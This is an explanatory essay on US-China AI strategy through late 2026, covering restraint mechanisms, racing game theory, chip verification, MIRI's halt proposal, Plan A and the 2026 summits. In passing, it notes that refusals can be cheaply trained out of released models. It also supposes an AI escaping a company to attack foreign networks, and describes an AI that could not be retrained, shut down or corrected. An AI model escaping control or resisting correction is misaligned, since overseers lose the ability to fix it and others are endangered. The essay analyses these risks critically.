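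Even if a guarantee worked, a rival would struggle to check it. The rival would need to know that none of the American systems it had seen could help overpower it, and that no secret systems existed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what an AI can do. A test can show that a system is able to plan a cyberattack, but if the system fails the test, the testers may have prompted it badly. Anyone with a model's parameters can cheaply train away its refusals, so the United States would also have to show that it had not altered the model since the inspection. Closer inspections would reassure China more but might teach it how to build better AI.

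### What the United States could do soon

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. For example, the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI should behave. This is one of the easier steps, because the country has already promised to respect sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and AI companies already write such documents. Adding the commitment would show what the country values, but it would not bind a government willing to rewrite the document or retrain the model.

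Mechanisms built into AI chips could enforce some limits on the systems that run on them, but the designers of these mechanisms expect the technology to need several more years of development. It would also do little to limit systems that are harmless in themselves but good at general research.

Institutions could slow changes of policy and make them more visible. The government could choose officials with a record of moderation and require a public process for changing the specifications of its AI. It could also tell Congress more about secret weapons. The Secretary of Defense can currently limit some information about the most sensitive programmes to a few senior members of congressional committees and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest ending this exception for weapons that AI helped to develop.

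They also want Congress to have more say over the use of force. Presidents have often acted without its approval, arguing that an operation was too limited to count as war, as in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018. A new law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

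These measures are feasible because they require little of the United States, but for the same reason they provide little reassurance on their own. They could even alarm a rival. If the Pentagon suddenly published rules for AI-designed superweapons, China might conclude that the United States was about to acquire them.

Private talks alone would do little to make a promise of restraint credible, since a government that planned to attack would give the same assurances as one that did not. But regular talks could let American officials find out whether China believed their promises before it decided to act on its fears.

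### Hostage chips and weapons that limit themselves

Stronger promises would require the United States to give up some control. One proposal is escrow, in which the United States deposits something valuable with a third party, which returns it only if the United States keeps its word. The parties could make the deposit as large as they liked. However, if the third party returned it on a fixed date, the United States could attack the next day.

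Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make a promise of restraint more believable by keeping a large number of AI chips in a country it did not control. It could use them over the internet for as long as it wanted, but if it attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A powerful enough United States might take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and its main target at the same moment. The host would also need to hold enough chips for their loss to matter, and that number would grow with the American economy.

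In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler described another option, "active shields", which are weapons that work only for defence. For example, a missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. This limit would be easier to trust than a rule allowing the missile to fire only after an attack, because the missile would only need to detect its location. If a weapon had to recognise an attack, its owner could fool it into firing first, or an enemy could fool it into not firing. With either limit, most of the American arsenal would have to be restricted, because China would still have to fear any unrestricted missiles.

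The United States might also arrange for its own military data centres to lose power automatically if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar provision, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic punishment is harder for a powerful state to block, but a false alarm could shut down the defences of a country that had done nothing wrong.

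Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and that it is far from obvious that it should. They discuss these mechanisms in case the danger of preventive war becomes much greater.

### How a rival's doubts make restraint easier

A little reassurance may be enough to keep a rival from attacking if it already doubts the danger. Suppose China would attack if it put its chance of being trampled above 30%. It sees a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 70% chance that the United States would then use it to trample China. Multiplying these gives about 34%, so China attacks. If American assurances reduced only the last figure, from 70% to 60%, the total would fall to about 29%, and China would wait. If China were certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that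 the United States would get it, the assurances would have to reduce the last figure to 30%.

If China expected to catch up within ten years, the leading state's promise of restraint would need to last only until then. China could use that time to improve its own AI or negotiate a more permanent settlement.

This is the best argument for trying restraint even though no single measure is convincing, but it weakens as AI improves. If Chinese leaders saw an American system making rapid progress on weapons, they would lose many of their doubts that a decisive advantage was possible. They would then want much stronger guarantees, just when the United States had less reason to offer them.

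### AI that refuses to crush smaller states

Forethought proposes that countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan demand a binding promise while they still have something to bargain with. The United States needs their support, chips and chipmaking equipment to compete with China. Those countries could offer these in exchange for access to the best American AI, and threaten to sell to China if the United States refused. They might later demand a way to destroy American data centres remotely if the United States cut off their access.

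If other countries fell far behind the United States, they would demand that American superintelligence refuse to help attack them or interfere with their independence. The United States could still grow until it produced, say, 99% of world output, while people in the other countries lived freely and became much richer than they are now. In the hopeful version, the United States gives up little by agreeing, because it never aimed to conquer Britain or Japan, and in return those countries cooperate with it and leave its data centres alone.

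Forethought also gives a pessimistic version, in which a truly binding promise would require the United States to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or bomb the data centres it ran on. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI. Other countries would also have to judge whether the AI could defeat the American government in a conflict, which Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war. If the AI's goals turned out to be wrong, nobody could correct them. A country might reasonably prefer an imperfect promise from the United States to a perfect one that required giving an AI this much power.

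### Strategies that rely less on trust

Two proposals from RAND combine restraint with safeguards in case it fails. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, the opposite of MAIM's threat of sabotage. He argues that MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War. In his view, peace depended on neither side being able to escape retaliation, and permanent threats to strike first would have made that peace less stable.

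Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He would add better intelligence about Chinese AI, continued American investment to keep the country from falling far behind, and protection for data centres, power grids and other essential systems. This combination, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and much later in some fields than in others, so that neither country ever faces sudden defeat.

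Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that their mix of resilience and new defences would keep America's options open whatever course AI took. Washington would then have less reason to panic if China pulled ahead, and less need to gamble on reaching AGI first. An anonymous blog review, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), objects that Beijing might see hardened American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. It adds that if AI began improving itself very quickly, riding out the transition might only postpone defeat.

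Both strategies make most sense if progress is gradual enough for defences to keep up. If one country suddenly gained the ability to disarm the other, the weaker country would again have to rely on the stronger one's promise of restraint.

### Whether the United States would accept limits

Restraint has some support in Washington. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, argues for a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more economic partnerships. They write that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, which still has its nuclear deterrent. But they note that American raids abroad and threats to seize land during the first year of Trump's second term conflict with such a policy. That conflict matters for AI because a state's reputation affects whether others believe its assurances.

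Official statements have also been inconsistent. Quaranto reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". That year's National Defense Strategy said that the United States could have "a decent peace" on terms that China could accept. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank in Virginia, dismissed that claim as "quite without substance". Chinese officials reading these statements would have good reason to think that American policy might change after an election or sooner.

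According to the model, a government that never intended to violate other states' sovereignty should be willing to accept a severe penalty for doing so, because it would never incur that penalty. In practice, it would worry about false alarms, a host country seizing its chips, and giving up options it might need in a war that someone else started. Patell and Guest add that rivals might use the same mechanisms to demand much more than respect for their sovereignty. Limits on one country alone could also help its competitors. *Agreements Have a Clock* warns that a government that holds back its own AI industry becomes exposed to progress abroad. A ban on developing certain capabilities has this problem, which a promise about how to use AI largely avoids.

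The United States has the most reason to accept limits before it becomes dominant, while it still fears an attack. It would have to decide whether a promise of restraint ruled out ordering Chinese AI laboratories to close, which Beijing might well see as trampling on its interests. To reassure Chinese leaders, the promise would probably have to let China keep developing advanced AI. The United States could then be far ahead, but it could not take over China's AI development.

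## Agreements to hold back together, up to December 2026

If one country alone holds back its AI, it is exposed to rivals that keep going. If the United States and China held back together, neither would have that problem, but each would have to trust the other to comply. How much trust they need depends on what each would do if it were sure the other had stopped.

Game theorists describe two possibilities. The table shows one state's payoffs in each, with higher numbers for the outcomes it prefers.

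| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This state holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

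In the trust dilemma, the state does better by matching its rival. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above 50%. So two states that would both prefer to hold back might still race, because each doubts that the other will hold back.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the risks of war, loss of control and a coup at home make even racing alone worse than mutual restraint. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too, and that threshold falls as racing looks worse.

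However, a government that wants dominance for its own sake, or is confident that its engineers can control superintelligence, might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. One such government is enough to start a race, because its rival would expect it to cheat.

### What RAND's models find

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when each game applies. In their model for RAND, two countries are developing AGI, and each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as war, misuse or loss of control. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance *x* of winning, which is below 50%. The countries are in a prisoner's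 dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second 20, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × (100 − 20), or 20. If both accelerate, each is back to a 50% chance, and both suffer the shared loss without improving their chances.

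If the shared cost is above 20, the payoffs rank in the same order as in the trust dilemma, and the confidence a country needs before it holds back is 20 divided by the shared cost.

| Shared cost of acceleration | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 10 | No level is enough |
| 25 | 80% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 20% |

In another version, the countries choose again in each round until one of them develops AGI. A country that accelerates may lose its rival's cooperation in every later round. This threat can keep both countries careful if they do better in the meantime by both being careful than by racing, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that cheats would face fewer rounds of punishment. It also fails if neither country can detect the other's cheating.

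Root's model gives less reason to expect cooperation. Cooperating would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Only shared dangers make cooperation possible.

These models show what governments would have to believe to cooperate, but not what they actually believe. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks. If Washington put the shared cost at 10 and Beijing put it at 40, Washington would accelerate regardless of what Beijing did, and Beijing would accelerate in response.

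In their model, holding back is also a weaker restraint than a halt, because a careful country still works towards AGI and one country still gets there first. If both countries agreed to be careful, each would still have an even chance of coming second, which would not reassure either if the winner could dominate the loser.

### How each country could check on the other

Inspections could change each government's estimate of what the other is doing, though not what either government wants. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 40% chance that China would keep an agreement, and inspectors would have an 80% chance of finding a secret project if there were one. If they find nothing, the chance that China is complying rises to about 77%. If inspectors would find only half of all secret projects, it rises to 57%. Both figures are above the 50% the United States needs to hold back in the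 trust dilemma above. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspections would not be enough unless a government caught cheating faced a penalty or its rival stopped holding back in response.

Most proposals would begin with computer chips. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing power, which takes up a lot of space in data centres. A government can count chips and control who receives them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set.

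Besides counting the chips, inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an existing one for customers. They could do this by visiting the site, attaching monitoring devices or, eventually, using tamper-resistant features built into the chips.

Inspections can also reveal too much. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn things that would help defeat it in a war. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly for this reason. The problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman concede that this describes AI in general, but they think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect because it would need the very largest data centres and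 nobody would yet depend on its product. A country could also keep its military AI at other sites.

This argument is less convincing now that AI companies sell the same general-purpose models they use to speed up their own research. A data centre that trains the next commercial model may also bring superintelligence closer. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips.

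### MIRI's proposal for a long halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's plan for a halt that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council.

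The agreement would ban developers from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban is strict even by the standards of 2025, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit to train. People could keep using existing models.

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. They could reach 10²² in about a week, so small secret runs would still be possible.

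The agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. Monitors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing work on uses such as self-driving cars. They think at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. Ideas are still much easier to hide than data centres, so this is the least reliable part of the plan.

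Countries that joined could keep using their chips under supervision. *Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, compares this with IAEA safeguards, which let states without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear plants if they accept inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

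### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different design, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes a world that follows the group's "Plan A", in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate existing chips and move them to licensed data centres ("whitesites"), where each country can inspect the other's work. The AI Futures Project estimates the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and Alexander says the monitoring technology could be ready in one or two years. The summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*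 puts the cost of the first monitoring hardware at several billion dollars, and the later cost at perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

Under Plan A, both countries cap how capable AI may be and raise the cap together in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they pause, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use these systems inside guarded data centres to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Companies can still sell AI, and people everywhere can use it. By ensuring that neither country can get ahead in secret, the plan tries to prevent a sudden shift in power, which would still be a risk if they only agreed to race more carefully.

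China would have a reason to accept Plan A, because it is behind and the agreement would turn a likely defeat into a tie. For the same reason, anyone in Washington who expects to win would be hard to persuade. To accept, the United States would have to value avoiding a war and keeping control of AI more than its chance of dominance.

The agreement would also have to cover economic growth. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%, so after ten years the ratio of the American economy to China's is nine times what it was at the start. Plan A confines the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties can monitor.

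Each country might still hide some chips. If China hid 1.5% of its chips, it would have about 65 in the open for every hidden one. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, and in a discussion of the plan it put the chance of success at less than 10%. A reader replied that China could gain even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States down. That objection matters most if China's open projects gain ground during the slowdown. But if the United States would otherwise have dominated China, China would benefit from the slowdown even without cheating, so it would have less reason to risk the agreement.

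Hidden chips are one reason Plan A aims to finish within about 15 years. Better chips and algorithms would also make cheating easier over time, and arms agreements seldom last. MIRI's longer halt would leave more time for safety research, but it would have to survive more elections and more technical progress.

Counting chips can support an agreement only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them, so a discovery that allowed superintelligence to run on a few chips could defeat either plan. One participant in an online debate about Plan A wanted to stop researchers from sharing such ideas. One of the plan's authors replied that it already includes efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how safe AI is. Another participant pointed out that if each country had officials in the other's laboratories, both governments would learn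 of the discovery, and each could then use it in secret.

### Enforcement against a state that refuses

If the United States and China agreed to stop developing more capable AI, another state could try to overtake them, and they would have to stop it. They would then be taking over another state's AI development, which the agreement was supposed to keep them from needing to do to each other.

Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would deny chips to states that stayed outside, then use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote more bluntly in a 2023 *TIME* article, quoted by Katzke and Futerman, that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

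Katzke and Futerman think such strikes would rarely be necessary, because a government that understood the dangers would not want to race if others were holding back. This may be true of governments that share their fears, but one that thought superintelligence was safe, or that hoped to become a great power while the others paused, would have no such reason to hold back.

The coalition's control of the chip supply is a better answer. Alexander notes that the companies and factories that matter are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them. A state that could not buy new chips would fall behind without anyone attacking it. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, so bombing a data centre in either country could be as dangerous as bombing one in China. The coalition would have to rely on cutting off chips and would have a serious problem if that failed.

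A state would also have less reason to resist if the agreement bound its enforcers. Russia, for example, would find a demand to stop building superintelligence less threatening if the United States and China had stopped too. But Russia would need to see the inspection results to believe they had stopped, and both countries would still have far more chips and better AI than anyone else.

A critical essay also titled *AI 2040* (2026) objects to this inequality. It argues that real agreements narrow what the parties can fight over, whereas Plan A might only help the United States and China use brute force in a well-informed way. The plan offers other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes these countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and says the two leaders do not strictly need them. Some countries might see this as domination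 by two states instead of one.

The other danger is that the United States or China leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that either could move quickly if it still had its chips, which would leave others little time to respond. Plan A would let each country install switches that could destroy the other's new computers. The countries could also build data centres where their rival could reach them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. China could then destroy American computers without attacking the United States itself.

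This would probably be safer than firing missiles at Virginia, but it would create a new reason to act first in a crisis, because a country that disabled its rival's computers before losing its own could gain a large lead. The plan would work best if both sides lost their computers at the same time, or if neither could protect its own.

### What governments agreed in 2026

The agreements governments made in 2026 are far more modest than either design. At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued the talks for what they could reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities, which gives Chinese officials a reason to say little. The two sides discussed AI again during trade talks in September, and China Daily's *Chinese,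 US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes those exchanges as candid and constructive.

Xi Jinping then visited Washington for a three-day summit. On 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows slight differences between their statements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". The White House uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, so the title does not mean that the two governments have agreed to limit superintelligence.

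Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, for example, American officials could use the channel to explain that they had not ordered the attack. But it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

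At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. They discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition. On the clearest commitment, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that this had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

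The understanding would do little to prevent dominance, as Bessent's distinction shows. It might reduce the risk that a machine starts a war, but a president could still order an attack planned by AI, and both countries could keep building more powerful systems. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because an inspector could not easily tell whether a human had made a decision or merely approved what a machine recommended.

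It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. The leaders spoke in Shenzhen within the promised month, but Bessent's account of the summit, as reported by AsiaOne, does not mention a session of the dialogue.

The two summits produced political commitments that, as the governments have described them, set no limit on training, allow no inspections and provide no penalties. Washington can still tighten its chip controls, as it did three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing can still build its own chips without disclosing how many it has. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved. A meeting between Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin on the same day also produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin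 Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

The commitments could still be a first step. MIRI's plan and the AI Futures Project's plan both depend on the two governments recognising a shared danger, and officials who talk regularly are more likely to do so. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, though the main unresolved issue is tariffs.

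Wider efforts have the same weakness. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed.

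On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The proposal binds no one unless governments adopt it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen four days before Guterres's call, had urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, but that Trump had opposed global rules that could constrain AI.
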